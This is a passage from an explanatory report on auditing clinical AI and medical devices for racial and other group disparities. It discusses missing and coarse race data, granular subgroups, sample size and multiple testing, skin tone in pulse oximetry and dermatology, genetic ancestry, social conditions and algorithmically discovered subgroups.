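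An auditor can at least calculate how much patients with no recorded race could change a result. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 80% among Asian patients whose race is recorded, but 35% of Asian patients with the disease have no recorded race. The sensitivity for all Asian patients could be anywhere from 52%, if the model missed all the patients with no recorded race, to 87%, if it caught them all. The auditor would need another source for the 35%, because the hospital's records don't include how many patients of unknown race are Asian. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company audited its own tool for approving treatments and reran its adjusted comparisons without patients coded "Unknown". The intervals for race widened, but the company's conclusions didn't change. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is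 Incomplete?* (2025) suggests comparing the effect of missing labels with the difference between two runs that have complete labels but different random seeds.

Medical records undercount multiracial patients. In the linked data, only 0.5% of patients listed as multiracial in either their medical record or the census were listed that way in both. Most of the patients with one race in their medical record and several in the census attended large practices that had no multiracial patients on record, probably because the practices' forms or software allowed only one choice. *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record* reports that 26.8% of 561 patients at a Kansas City children's hospital reported two or more categories, but the records showed 11.6%.

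Even with complete answers, the auditor has to decide where to count patients who report more than one race. Under OMB's 2024 standard, a patient who is Black and White can count in both groups, in a separate group for that combination, or in a single multiracial group. Counting the patient in both keeps the groups large but makes them overlap, which makes their results more similar. A single multiracial group could include more than half of all Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives. Freed and colleagues used a fourth rule and counted a Black and White child as Black.

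Some audits avoid the problem by comparing White patients with everyone else. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) did this for a model that identifies depression from medical records, and found no significant difference between White patients and the 27% who were "non-White". But good results for Asian patients could cancel out poor results for Black patients in the "non-White" average.

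## Audits repeated with finer racial groups

An average for Asian or Hispanic patients can hide differences within the group, just as an average for "non-White" patients can. An auditor can check for these differences by repeating the audit with the same model, patients and measures, but splitting each coarse group into finer ones, such as Chinese, Indian and Korean within Asian. Any new gap must come from the new grouping or from chance.

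Suppose a hospital has 300 sick White patients and 300 sick Asian patients, and its model flags 75% of each group. Among the Asian patients, it flags 85% of the 200 who are Chinese and 55% of the 100 who are Filipino. A coarse audit shows no gap between White and Asian patients, but a granular one shows a 30-point gap between Chinese and Filipino patients. At a second hospital with 100 sick Chinese patients and 200 sick Filipino patients, the same model's sensitivity for Asian patients would be 65%. The coarse audits at the two hospitals would give different results for Asian patients only because the mix of patients differs.

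Disease rates can differ enough between subgroups of a coarse racial group to give even an accurate model unequal error rates across them. Gordon, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of Asian-American subgroups masks meaningful differences in health and health risks*, studied members of a northern California health plan aged 45 to 84. After adjustment for age and sex, 23.1% of the 274,909 Asian members had diabetes, but the rate was 15.6% for Chinese members and 31.9% for Filipino members. Even these subgroups are partly guesses, since only 51% of the South Asian members had stated their ethnicity and the researchers assigned the rest by surname.

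### Emergency visits in Boston

Movva and colleagues audited five risk scores using data from 418,000 visits by 201,000 adults to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Two were existing scores that combine vital signs and age, the National Early Warning Score and the Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage score. The researchers trained the other three on the hospital's data to predict one outcome each: admission to hospital (about 45% of visits), a critical outcome (about 6%) and a return to the emergency department within 72 hours (about 3%). A critical outcome was death in hospital, or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. For each score, they calculated the AUC, the false positive rate, the share of missed cases and the area under the precision-recall curve. They did this first for four coarse racial groups and then for 26 granular ones.

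Four of the 26 groups are still coarse, because they contain the patients who chose only a broad category such as "Asian". These patients accounted for 92% of visits by White patients, 83% of those by Black patients, 39% of those by Asian patients and 9% of those by Hispanic patients. Only about 20% of all patients gave a more specific group.

For the three trained scores, performance differed significantly between a coarse group and at least one of its granular groups in 34 of the 48 combinations of coarse group, outcome and measure. False positive rates differed in all 12 combinations of coarse group and outcome, but AUC differed in only six. By the precision-recall measure, the admission score performed worse for South American, Colombian and Mexican patients than for Hispanic patients as a whole, and better for Salvadoran patients. Brazilian patients, whom the hospital's codes classify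 as White, got worse predictions than White patients overall for all three outcomes.

Movva and colleagues then compared the variation within coarse groups to the variation between them. They calculated the standard deviation of each measure across the four coarse groups. They also calculated it across the granular groups inside each coarse group, and averaged those four values. The variation within coarse groups was larger in 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, and more than twice as large in some.

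Chance could make performance seem to vary more within coarse groups than between them, because the granular groups are smaller and their estimates are noisier. Even if a model worked equally well for everyone, estimates that were typically off by 5 points would have a standard deviation of about 5 points. The researchers therefore shrank the coarse groups at random until their average size matched that of the granular groups. Performance still varied less between coarse groups than within them in the same nine combinations. This check probably removes only part of the noise, because a set of unequal groups is noisier than a set of equal groups with the same average size. The six White groups average about 40,700 visits, but five of them have fewer than 9,000. The finding that performance varies within coarse groups is more certain than the finding that it varies more within them than between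 them, because the significance tests don't depend on this comparison.

For admissions and critical outcomes, none of the four measures was significantly correlated with the number of patients in a group. Every measure except AUC was correlated with how often the outcome occurred in the group, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.88. For example, the hospital admitted Brazilian patients less often than other White patients, and the score missed more of their admissions and raised fewer false alarms. Movva and colleagues conclude that the score underestimated these patients' risk, but an accurate score could show the same pattern in any lower-risk group. Their finding that calibration error also varied between granular groups is better evidence of a fault in the score.

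The granular groups also differed in their illnesses and in how the same inputs related to their risk. Black patients who named a specific group, such as Cape Verdean, had fewer other illnesses than those who didn't, perhaps because more of them were immigrants. In three of the four coarse groups, the triage level that nurses assigned on arrival predicted critical outcomes differently across granular groups. Adding a separate term for each granular group to a score would only raise or lower all of a group's scores together, without changing the AUC within that group.

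All of the data came from one emergency department, so the results for Guatemalan patients in Boston, for example, may not hold in Houston.

### The PREVENT equations in California

*Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) tested PREVENT on 361,778 primary care patients of Sutter Health, a health system in northern California. The table shows the results for cardiovascular disease of any kind, including heart failure. An event is a patient's first diagnosis during follow-up or a death from the disease.

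| | Patients | Events | Concordance index | Calibration slope (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 193,337 | 15,274 | 0.79 | 1.18 (1.11–1.25) |
| Black | 12,134 | 1,092 | 0.77 | 1.16 (1.09–1.23) |
| All Hispanic | 40,897 | 2,249 | 0.80 | 1.02 (0.94–1.10) |
| Mexican | 19,528 | 1,074 | 0.80 | 1.01 (0.92–1.10) |
| Puerto Rican | 861 | 44 | 0.82 | 0.95 (0.54–1.36) |
| All Asian | 81,424 | 2,606 | 0.83 | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) |
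| Asian Indian | 25,182 | 579 | 0.85 | 0.99 (0.90–1.08) |
| Chinese | 24,313 | 729 | 0.83 | 0.73 (0.67–0.80) |
| Filipino | 11,539 | 531 | 0.79 | 0.77 (0.72–0.82) |
| Japanese | 4,174 | 234 | 0.79 | 0.85 (0.76–0.94) |
| Korean | 2,369 | 71 | 0.82 | 0.79 (0.64–0.93) |
| Vietnamese | 2,369 | 69 | 0.83 | 0.86 (0.78–0.95) |

Yan and colleagues calculated this calibration slope differently from the one defined earlier, by dividing each group into ten bands of predicted risk and fitting a straight line through the observed risks. A slope of 0.73 means that when predicted risk rises by 10 percentage points, observed risk rises by 7.3 points. They interpret a slope below 1 as overestimated risk and a slope above 1 as underestimated risk. The slope was 0.84 for Asian patients overall, but 0.99 for Asian Indian patients and 0.73 for Chinese patients, the two largest Asian groups.

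Even the slope of 0.99 is compatible with predictions that are too high. If a model predicts risks of 2%, 4% and 8% in three bands, and the observed risks are 1%, 3% and 7%, the slope is exactly 1 although every prediction is too high. The average predicted risk exceeded the observed risk by 23% for Japanese patients and 54% for Chinese patients, with the other Asian groups in between. The equation therefore overestimated risk for Asian Indian patients by at least 23%.

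Part of this excess may come from how the study measured observed risk. PREVENT predicts events over ten years, but the average follow-up was 8.1 years, and the observed risks seem to be simple shares of patients who had an event. The 5.5% reported for Hispanic patients is 2,249 divided by 40,897. This method would miss events that happened after a patient left the health system, so accurate predictions would look too high. Shorter follow-up can't explain why the equation did worse for Chinese patients than for Asian Indian patients, because the Chinese patients were followed slightly longer (8.4 years against 8.0).

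Yan and colleagues still concluded that the PREVENT equations performed well. They considered the overestimates slight, and PREVENT ranked patients by risk at least as well within the Asian and Hispanic groups as within the White and Black groups. They also compared PREVENT with the pooled cohort equations, an older tool for predicting heart attacks and strokes, which significantly overestimated risk in every group. PREVENT's slopes for the same outcome were closer to 1.

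A reader could accept all of this and still disagree with the conclusion, because a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs an accurate risk estimate, and good ranking doesn't guarantee one. In five of the six Asian groups in the table, the whole interval for the slope lies below 1. If the average error for Chinese patients applied at every level of risk, a Chinese patient with a predicted risk of 7.5% would have a true risk of about 4.9%. PREVENT can improve on the pooled cohort equations and still be inaccurate. The study also left out 339,715 people, 45% of those otherwise eligible, because their records lacked an input such as cholesterol. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*, a review of a blood pressure guideline, omits these qualifications when it cites the study as showing robust calibration across racial and ethnic groups.

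Filipino and Mexican patients had similar ages, blood pressure, cholesterol and rates of diabetes, but PREVENT overestimated risk only for the Filipino patients. This suggests that the equation lacks some relevant information. Yan and colleagues suggest that recalibrating it for different groups may help.

Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups*, tested PREVENT on 542,848 adults at Kaiser Permanente Southern California. They adjusted their estimates of observed risk for people who left before ten years. They too found that PREVENT performed well overall and that its performance varied among Asian groups. Filipino adults made up 32% of their Asian patients, compared with 14% in the northern California study, so the two results for "Asian" patients describe different populations. In the southern California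 study, 24% of Asian patients gave no specific ethnicity.

The southern California study also shows that merging Asian patients with Pacific Islanders, as many datasets still do, can hide differences in cardiovascular risk. After adjustment for age and sex, Pacific Islanders had 5.97 cardiovascular events per 1,000 people a year, compared with 5.22 for White adults and 3.73 for Asian adults. The rate for Korean adults was 2.55.

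### How many patients a finer group needs

Finer groups make each result less certain, and in the heart-scan audit by Feeney and colleagues most of the coarse groups were already too small to judge. The northern California study had only 44 Puerto Rican patients with events. If a model flagged 80% of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from roughly 68% to 92%. The interval for PREVENT's calibration slope among Puerto Rican patients runs from 0.54 to 1.36, so the equation might greatly overestimate their risk or underestimate it. Yan and colleagues count the equation as accurate for the Hispanic subgroups, whose intervals all include 1. That is reasonable for Mexican patients, but the Puerto Rican interval is so wide that it would include 1 even if the equation were badly wrong.

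Telling a sensitivity of 80% from one of 75% requires much larger groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 1,090 affected patients in each group, or about 18,000 patients per group at a prevalence of 6%. None of the Asian groups in the northern California study had 1,090 events. In the Boston data, where about 6% of visits led to a critical outcome, only two of the 26 groups had 18,000 visits, and both consisted of people who gave only a coarse category. For admission, a much more common outcome, about 2,400 visits would be enough, and 12 groups had that many.

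Some groups are too small for any result to be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for a given group size and overall rate of flagging. If a model leaves 60% of all patients unflagged, chance alone would leave all five patients in a group unflagged 8% of the time (0.6⁵). An auditor using a 5% significance level could therefore never show that the model flags too few people in that group, even if it flags none of them.

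Published intervals may also be too narrow. Only 24 Vietnamese patients in the northern California study developed heart failure, but the interval for their slope runs from 0.60 to 0.74, half as wide as the interval for Asian Indian patients, who had 302 cases. The intervals seem to reflect only how closely the ten bands follow a straight line, without accounting for the number of cases in each band. With 24 cases, chance alone makes the overall rate uncertain by about 40% in either direction.

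### Remedies for small groups and their costs

An auditor who tests 26 groups on three outcomes and four measures runs 312 tests. If the model worked equally well for everyone, about 16 would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Movva and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This makes false alarms rare but real gaps harder to detect. With 312 tests, distinguishing a sensitivity of 80% from one of 75% would take about 2,960 affected patients per group, instead of 1,090 for a single test.

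The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when groups overlap, as "Korean patients" and "Korean women" do. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) used a bootstrap method that accounts for the overlap. It scored each of 158 subgroups by combining the subgroup's death rate with the difference in AUC between two models for predicting death in intensive care. Heart patients aged 80 or over had the highest score, but there were too few of them for a firm conclusion. Only the broad group of all heart patients had both a statistically clear result and enough people.

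Another remedy is to move a small group's estimate towards the average for a larger population. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 80% for Hispanic patients overall and 60% for a granular group that includes 44 patients with the condition. If true sensitivities typically vary by about 5 points between granular groups, the usual formula gives the group's own result a weight of 31%, and the combined estimate is 74%. With 440 such patients, the weight would be 82% and the estimate 64%. Combined estimates are more accurate on average across many groups. But if the small group's true sensitivity is 60%, an estimate of 74% hides most of the gap. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) makes a related objection, that Bayesian estimates may be more accurate but don't allow the same statistical and ethical evaluation as a confidence interval.

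Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, borrow information in a different way. They start from the fact that

share missed in a group = share missed overall × (group's share of missed patients ÷ group's share of all patients with the outcome)

If a model misses 30% of cases overall, and a group accounts for 2% of the patients with the outcome but 4% of those missed, the model misses 60% of that group's cases. This is the ordinary calculation rearranged, but the researchers improve on it by estimating the two shares with statistical models fitted to many more patients than the few whom the model missed. To do this, they assume that race adds no information about a patient's risk once the clinical details are known. Auditors often need to test this assumption, and it was false for granular groups in the Boston data. In the researchers' simulations,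 however, the method still worked well when the assumption was wrong.

They applied the method to a model that a Midwestern health system used to decide which COVID-19 patients to transfer to a dedicated hospital. The audit covered 3,649 patients, of whom about 55 were American Indian or Alaska Native. An earlier method estimated that the model missed 100% of cases in this group, but it could not give an interval for that estimate. The new method gave a more plausible estimate, but its interval ran from 0% to 100%. It worked better for Black patients, greatly narrowing the interval for this group even though the data included only 11 missed cases.

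Wastvedt and colleagues also tried using the records of 8,449 other patients from the same health system, who had no risk score, to help estimate which kinds of patients belong to each racial group. The method gives outside data more weight the better they predict group membership among the audited patients. The extra records received a weight of 0.004, so they added almost nothing to the estimates.

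When records say only "Asian", an auditor can try to infer a finer group from the patient's name. *ℓBISG* (2026) does this with lists of Chinese, Korean, Japanese and South Asian names, because its census data give each area's share of Asian people but not of these smaller groups. According to the paper, the method can perform poorly when some groups' lists overlap more than others'.

Pooling data from several hospitals adds patients but can mean losing the finer racial labels. Adu Bonsu combined two intensive care databases that coded race differently, and had to merge one database's granular groups into coarser ones. Pooling can also make a difference between hospitals look like a racial gap, as it did in the X-ray audit where most of the Asian patients came from Stanford.

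### Testing the audit itself

Nobody knows the true gaps among real patients, so it is hard to tell whether an audit has missed one. Roy and colleagues therefore tested their audit procedure on simulated patients with built-in gaps. They simulated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and grouped the patients in 15 ways, including by race, age, income and access to food.

For each grouping, they calculated the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect, based on how many patients in the smallest group had the outcome.

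| Grouping | Patients with the outcome in the smallest group | Detectable gap | Average measured gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (five groups) | 9 | 60 points | 27 points | 11 of 16 |
| Access to food (two groups) | 123 | 16 points | 19 points | 16 of 16 |
| Age (four groups) | 30 | 33 points | 11 points | 0 of 16 |

The racial gap was larger than the gap for access to food but was statistically significant less often. The age gap was never significant, but the audit could easily have missed a real difference of 11 points. Roy and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest detectable gap beside every measured one. This would help readers, although the detectable gap is only a rough guide. By their formula, the audit shouldn't reliably detect a racial gap of 27 points, but it did for most diseases, probably because the formula uses only the smallest group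 while the test uses all of them.

Another part of the procedure tries to identify whether a gap comes from the model or from faulty labels. It was right in all 144 simulated cases when the researchers specified which inputs carried the bias. When they gave it unrelated inputs, it missed the faulty model in all 48 cases, finding no meaningful gap in 36 and attributing the gap to the labels in 12. Nothing in the output indicated an error. Auditors working with real patient data rarely know which inputs carry a bias.

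Two auditors with the same data could also reach different conclusions if they use different statistical tests. *FairTree* (2026) compared two tests on simulated data with known differences between groups. In samples of 500, one test usually found the difference even when the smaller group made up only 20% of the sample, while the other had little chance of finding it whatever the group sizes.

### Training on finer groups

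In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) tested whether training a model on finer racial labels closes the gaps that finer groups reveal. They used census records from California to predict income and commuting time, so the results aren't clinical. They trained models by six methods, with Asian people and Pacific Islanders labelled as one group, two groups or more than ten. In every case, they measured the largest gap in sensitivity among the finest groups.

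Training on the finest labels didn't always give the smallest gap. For commuting time, the smallest gap, 3 points, came from a method that used only two groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that models may fit very small groups too closely, or that some groups are similar enough to benefit from being treated as one. Fitting small groups too closely also happens in clinical data, as with the racial terms that made colorectal cancer predictions too extreme for Asian patients. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing the training labels by experiment, but generally auditing at the finest level available and showing the uncertainty.

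Watson, Chambers and colleagues (2024), in *From prediction to practice*, compared detailed and broad ethnic labels in models that predict kidney and liver problems during chemotherapy in UK hospitals. Overall performance was nearly identical. Predictions were better with detailed labels for women and for Indian and Pakistani patients, but better with broad labels for men and older patients. The researchers also replaced detailed treatment labels with broad ones, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. They suspect that predictions for women were worse with broad labels because the broad treatment labels hid differences between breast cancer treatments. The hospital used for this comparison had only 144 patients.

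### Race combined with sex or age

A model can perform equally well across races and across sexes but worse for some combinations of the two. Suppose its sensitivity is 60% for Black women and White men, and 80% for Black men and White women, with equal numbers of sick patients in each group. The average is then 70% for Black patients, White patients, women and men, so an audit by race alone or by sex alone would find no gap.

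Combining race or ethnicity with sex can also show which one matters more. In the northern California health plan that Gordon and colleagues studied, diabetes was more common among men than women in every racial and ethnic group, but it was more common among Filipino women (28.7%) than Chinese men (17.9%). An audit of "Asian women" would therefore still mix people at very different risk.

Splitting the 26 Boston groups by sex and into four age bands would make 208 groups, many of them tiny. In their simulations, Roy and colleagues found the largest gap, 70 points, when they combined race with insurance. The smallest group had about three patients with the outcome. With three patients, sensitivity can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so chance can easily create a gap that large. The researchers didn't test the gap for significance, and they didn't combine race with sex or age.

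Auditors with limited data may have to choose between using finer racial groups and combining race with age. In an earlier audit of the COVID-19 model, Wastvedt and colleagues combined race with age, but had enough patients for only three racial groups: White, Black and everyone else. Error rates differed by age and between Black and White patients. The researchers considered the result for "everyone else" of little use because that group included both Asian and American Indian patients. In the later audit, they separated these patients but left age out.

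Borrowing strength could help here too, if a model can learn about Black women from Black men and White women. Wang and colleagues tested this on the census data by training models on one group at a time, with the same number of people each time, and measuring the AUC for Black women. When the models predicted income, the choice of training group made almost no difference. When they predicted commuting time, the AUC was 0.67 after training on Black women, 0.64 after training on Black men, 0.63 after training on White women and 0.59 after training on White men. Even the best mixture of Black men and White women did not match training on Black women. In a third task, predicting enrolment in public health insurance, such a mixture worked almost as well as records from Black women. The results were noisy, but they suggest that an auditor should check whether borrowing works for a particular outcome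 before relying on it.

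## Audits that group patients by something other than race

Finer racial groups still depend on how people describe their origins and on the options a form gives them. Auditors can also group patients by skin tone, genetic ancestry or social conditions, or let software find groups in the data, but few do. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 fairness studies of healthcare AI. Of these, 47 compared racial or ethnic groups, but only six compared patients by insurance and five by income. Neither skin tone nor genetic ancestry appears in the review's list of variables.

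### Skin tone and the pulse oximeter

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger, shines red and infrared light through the finger, and estimates how much of the haemoglobin in the blood is carrying oxygen. Although it isn't an AI system, its errors carry over into the many risk scores that use its readings.

Recent concern about those errors began with a comparison by self-reported race. It covered patients at the University of Michigan Hospital in 2020 who had a blood test within minutes of an oximeter reading of 92% to 96%. The true oxygen level was below 88%, which is dangerously low, in 11.7% of these tests for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients. The finding prompted the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to warn about the devices' limitations, as Marlar, Knabe and colleagues recount in *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race* (2024).

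Comparing patients by race can't identify the cause of a gap in pulse oximeter readings, since Black and White patients may also differ in their illnesses or circulation. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* reports an experiment on live pigs in which pigment made the absorption of red light less sensitive to changes in oxygen. This is good evidence that skin colour itself distorts the readings.

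Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured the effect in 903 intensive care patients in England. They tested five fingertip models that the National Health Service (NHS) had given people with COVID-19 to use at home, and compared each reading with a blood sample taken immediately afterwards. They also measured the colour of each patient's hand with an instrument and converted it to an "individual typology angle":

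angle = arctan[(lightness − 50) ÷ yellowness]

Skin with a lightness of 65 and a yellowness of 15 has an angle of 45°, which counts as light. With the same yellowness and a lightness of 35, the angle is −45°, which counts as dark.

At the same true oxygen level, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a typical dark-skinned patient than for a typical light-skinned one. The NHS had told people at home to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. When the true level was 92% or lower, the devices read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of cases for dark skin and 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin, depending on the model. False alarms were less common for dark skin.

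A small shift can have this effect because many readings fall close to the threshold. Suppose a patient's true level is 92% and the device's readings average 92.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. About 16% of the readings will be above 94%. If darker skin raises the average by 1.5 points, to 94%, half of the readings will be above that threshold. The usual test of an oximeter combines systematic and random error into one number, the root mean square error. In this example it rises from 1.6 to 2.5 points, so the device would pass a test with a limit of 3 points in both cases. Martin and colleagues likewise found no consistent pattern by skin tone in this measure, although the share of missed cases differed greatly.

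The FDA's updated guidance on testing pulse oximeters is still in draft. Guidance from 2013 recommended at least ten test subjects, including at least two with dark skin or 15% of the group, whichever was larger. Sleep Review reports that only 25% of the FDA's summaries of oximeters cleared since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin colour. In January 2025 the FDA proposed larger studies that would assess skin tone with both the typology angle and the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten shades. The recommended minimum is 150 people across three skin-tone groups, according to MedTech Dive. The draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, describes its recommendations as nonbinding. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is only a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027.

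The draft may also be too lenient. According to Martin and colleagues, it would allow a difference of 1.5 points across 100° of skin tone at the oxygen levels they studied. The largest difference they found was about that size, so a device could pass and still miss far more cases in dark-skinned patients.

### Race and skin colour in the same patients

Marlar and colleagues grouped the same 579 surgical patients by self-reported race and by skin colour, which research staff had matched to a chart running from 1 (lightest) to 10. Black patients' scores ranged from 1 to 9 and White patients' from 1 to 6, with many patients in the two groups sharing the same score. The researchers concluded that race is not a substitute for skin colour. They found no clinically significant difference in the oximeter's accuracy under either grouping.

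The scores clearly overlap, but the study is weak evidence that the oximeter works equally well for everyone. Only 25 patients scored 6 or higher, only 20 of the 4,030 readings missed a dangerously low oxygen level, and the company behind the oximeter technology had sponsored the trials that supplied the patients. Compared with the blood tests, the oximeter also read about 0.9 points higher for patients who scored 6 than for those who scored 1, and 0.7 points higher for Black patients than for White patients. Marlar and colleagues consider these differences too small to matter, but in the English study, differences of this size accompanied much higher shares of missed cases.

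Other reassuring results have similar problems. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a systematic review, found that nine of 18 prospective clinical studies reported no inaccuracy related to skin tone. The largest of the nine included 400 patients, only one of whom had dark skin.

An instrument reading of skin pigment would be the best basis for an audit, but *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* notes that staff don't routinely measure pigment and records don't consistently include it, so clinicians use race instead. Skin tone also varies across the body, and Martin and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which site is most relevant to an oximeter.

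### Skin tone scales in dermatology

Auditors of dermatology AI usually rely on the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts people into six types by how easily their skin burns and tans. *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research* points out that the scale's designers intended it only for non-Hispanic White people and that types V and VI came later. Two people with the same skin colour can burn differently, so the scale is a poor measure of colour.

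*Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (Weir, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared three scales with a colorimeter, which measures colour at the skin's surface, in 64 patients at a cancer centre. In the table, agreement is 1 if repeated assessments always match. The last column shows how poorly a scale's categories separate measured skin colours, so lower values are better.

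| Method | Categories | Agreement | Overlap in measured colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick | 6 types | Not tested in person | 10.59 |
| Monk | 10 shades | 0.75 | 2.70 |
| Pantone | 138 shades | 0.37 for undertone, 0.45 for depth | 7.59 |
| Colorimeter | Continuous | 0.98 | – |

The Monk scale did best of the three, but a second index showed weak separation for all of them. The Fitzpatrick types also grouped patients of different races together. The ten patients with type IV included four who were White, two who were Black, one who was Asian and one who was American Indian.

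The researchers then ran a melanoma-detection model on 587 images of harmless skin spots. On the Fitzpatrick scale, only type VI had a clearly different distribution of risk scores. On the Monk scale, shades 8 and 9 stood out with higher average scores, which could mean more false alarms for these patients. Weir and colleagues conclude that the Monk scale better captures differences in the model's scores. Some of its advantage may be noise, because ten shades divide the images into smaller groups than six types do. The test included no melanomas, so it can't show whether the model misses more cancers in dark skin.

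Most image collections have no skin tone labels, and adding them later is difficult. Colours extracted from close-up images barely agreed with the colorimeter readings (0.00 to 0.19). Users of an image-labelling app chose the same Fitzpatrick type as the dermatologist only 55.8% of the time. Lighting mattered too, since raters using photographs taken in white light chose Monk shades that were on average 0.7 of a step lighter than those chosen in person. A developer who wants to audit a dermatology model by skin tone therefore needs to measure patients' skin tone in person.

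### Genetic ancestry

Researchers estimate genetic ancestry by comparing a person's DNA with samples from reference populations. Ancestry is most relevant when one genetic variant has a large effect and is much more common in some populations than in others. For example, the epilepsy drug carbamazepine can cause a life-threatening skin reaction in people with one variant of the HLA-B gene. That variant is fairly common in southern China and much of South-East Asia but rare in Japan, Korea and Europe. Similarly, certain variants of the APOL1 gene are common in West Africa and rare in people without recent African ancestry, and having two copies raises the risk of kidney disease.

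A model that predicts kidney failure without genetic data might underestimate the risk of people who have two copies of a gene variant that contributes to it. Suppose the variant makes up 20% of the copies of the gene in one ancestral population and is absent from another. A person with 80% of their ancestry from the first population has about a 16% chance of inheriting the variant from each parent (0.8 × 0.2), and so about a 2.6% chance of having two copies. For a person with 20% of this ancestry, the chances are 4% and 0.16%. The chance of having two copies rises smoothly with the share of ancestry, so any cutoff between groups is arbitrary. If an auditor set the cutoff at 50%, a person with 51% of this ancestry (a 1% chance of two copies) would be in the same group as a person with 100% (a 4% chance). The auditor can avoid this problem by plotting the model's performance against the share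 of ancestry.

Even here, ancestry is a proxy for the variant. If researchers know the variant, a genetic test identifies the affected patients, including those whose ancestry made them unlikely carriers. Ancestry is more useful when many variants matter or nobody knows which ones do. Were and colleagues suggest that ancestry data can improve models that might otherwise use race, but warn against using race as a proxy for genetic variation.

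An audit by ancestry also misses the effects of how other people see a patient. Two people with the same mix of ancestry may look different and be treated differently by staff as a result. The care-management algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs because hospitals and insurers had spent less on their care. An audit by ancestry might have found a similar gap, since ancestry correlates with race in the United States, but it could have led readers to attribute a difference in care to genetics.

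### Social conditions

Insurance, income, language and neighbourhood can affect both how ill people are and how much of that illness appears in their records. In the X-ray audit that began the underdiagnosis dispute, the model missed disease more often in people on Medicaid. Were and colleagues recommend asking whether data on social conditions could supplement or replace race in any model that uses it.

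The conditions that matter depend on the tool. At Stanford Health Care, Mahamadou and colleagues interviewed 28 people, including patients, clinicians and developers, and asked which groups each of three AI tools might harm. They identified six groups for a tool that aims to reduce unnecessary laboratory tests, four for a readmission model and one for a model that looks for a rare heart condition. Most of these groups were defined by social or clinical circumstances rather than legally protected traits. The interviews didn't test whether the tools performed worse for these groups, and they could miss risks that no participant thought of.

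Insurance status is the easiest social condition to find in US records because hospitals need it for billing, but it is a crude measure. Most Americans over 65 have Medicare, whatever their income, so comparing Medicare with private insurance largely compares age groups.

When records don't include income, an auditor can use the patient's address and an index of neighbourhood deprivation, which combines local figures such as income, education and housing quality. Everyone in a neighbourhood gets the same value, so the index can hide much of the gap between poor patients and others. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 60% for poor patients and 80% for everyone else. If 60% of the sick patients in deprived neighbourhoods are poor, compared with 20% elsewhere, sensitivity will be 68% in deprived neighbourhoods and 76% in the rest, and the auditor will measure a gap of 8 points instead of 20.

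Audits can't simply group patients by social conditions instead of race, because racism is one reason those conditions differ between racial groups. If discrimination by employers leaves more Black patients on Medicaid, comparing Black and White patients within each type of insurance hides the harm from that discrimination. Racial differences can also persist after adjusting for social conditions, as they did in the family-history study by Zink and colleagues.

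### Groups found by software

All of these groupings require the auditor to know in advance what might matter. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used software to look for groups that nobody had named. Using 223,228 chest X-rays from Stanford, they trained a model to detect an enlarged heart and measured its performance on 22,281 of them.

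To find the groups, a separate network trained on ordinary captioned pictures converts each X-ray into a list of numbers that describes how it looks. Software then shortens this list, adds the disease model's prediction, and sorts the X-rays into clusters with similar appearance and predictions. Bissoto and colleagues formed the clusters from one set of images, then assigned the test images to them. They described each cluster by the recorded traits, such as age or X-ray view, that were unusually common in it.

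The software found 15 groups, and the disease model's accuracy across them ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 (0.90 in the paper's abstract). Accuracy ranged only from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded data, such as sex, age, race, other diseases and X-ray view. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that their method reveals larger gaps than a conventional audit.

The comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the software used the model's predictions to form the groups, which can produce a large accuracy gap even when the model has no fault. In the earlier theoretical example, every predicted risk was correct, but grouping patients by the model's decision would give accuracies of 40% and 90%, because 40% of flagged patients had the outcome and 90% of unflagged patients didn't.

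Something similar seems to have happened with the X-rays. The group with an accuracy of 0.61 consisted almost entirely of images the model had marked as diseased, so sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 2%. The three groups with the lowest accuracy all had unusually high predicted scores. Without them, accuracy ranged from 0.83 to 0.92, a narrower range than in the conventional audit.

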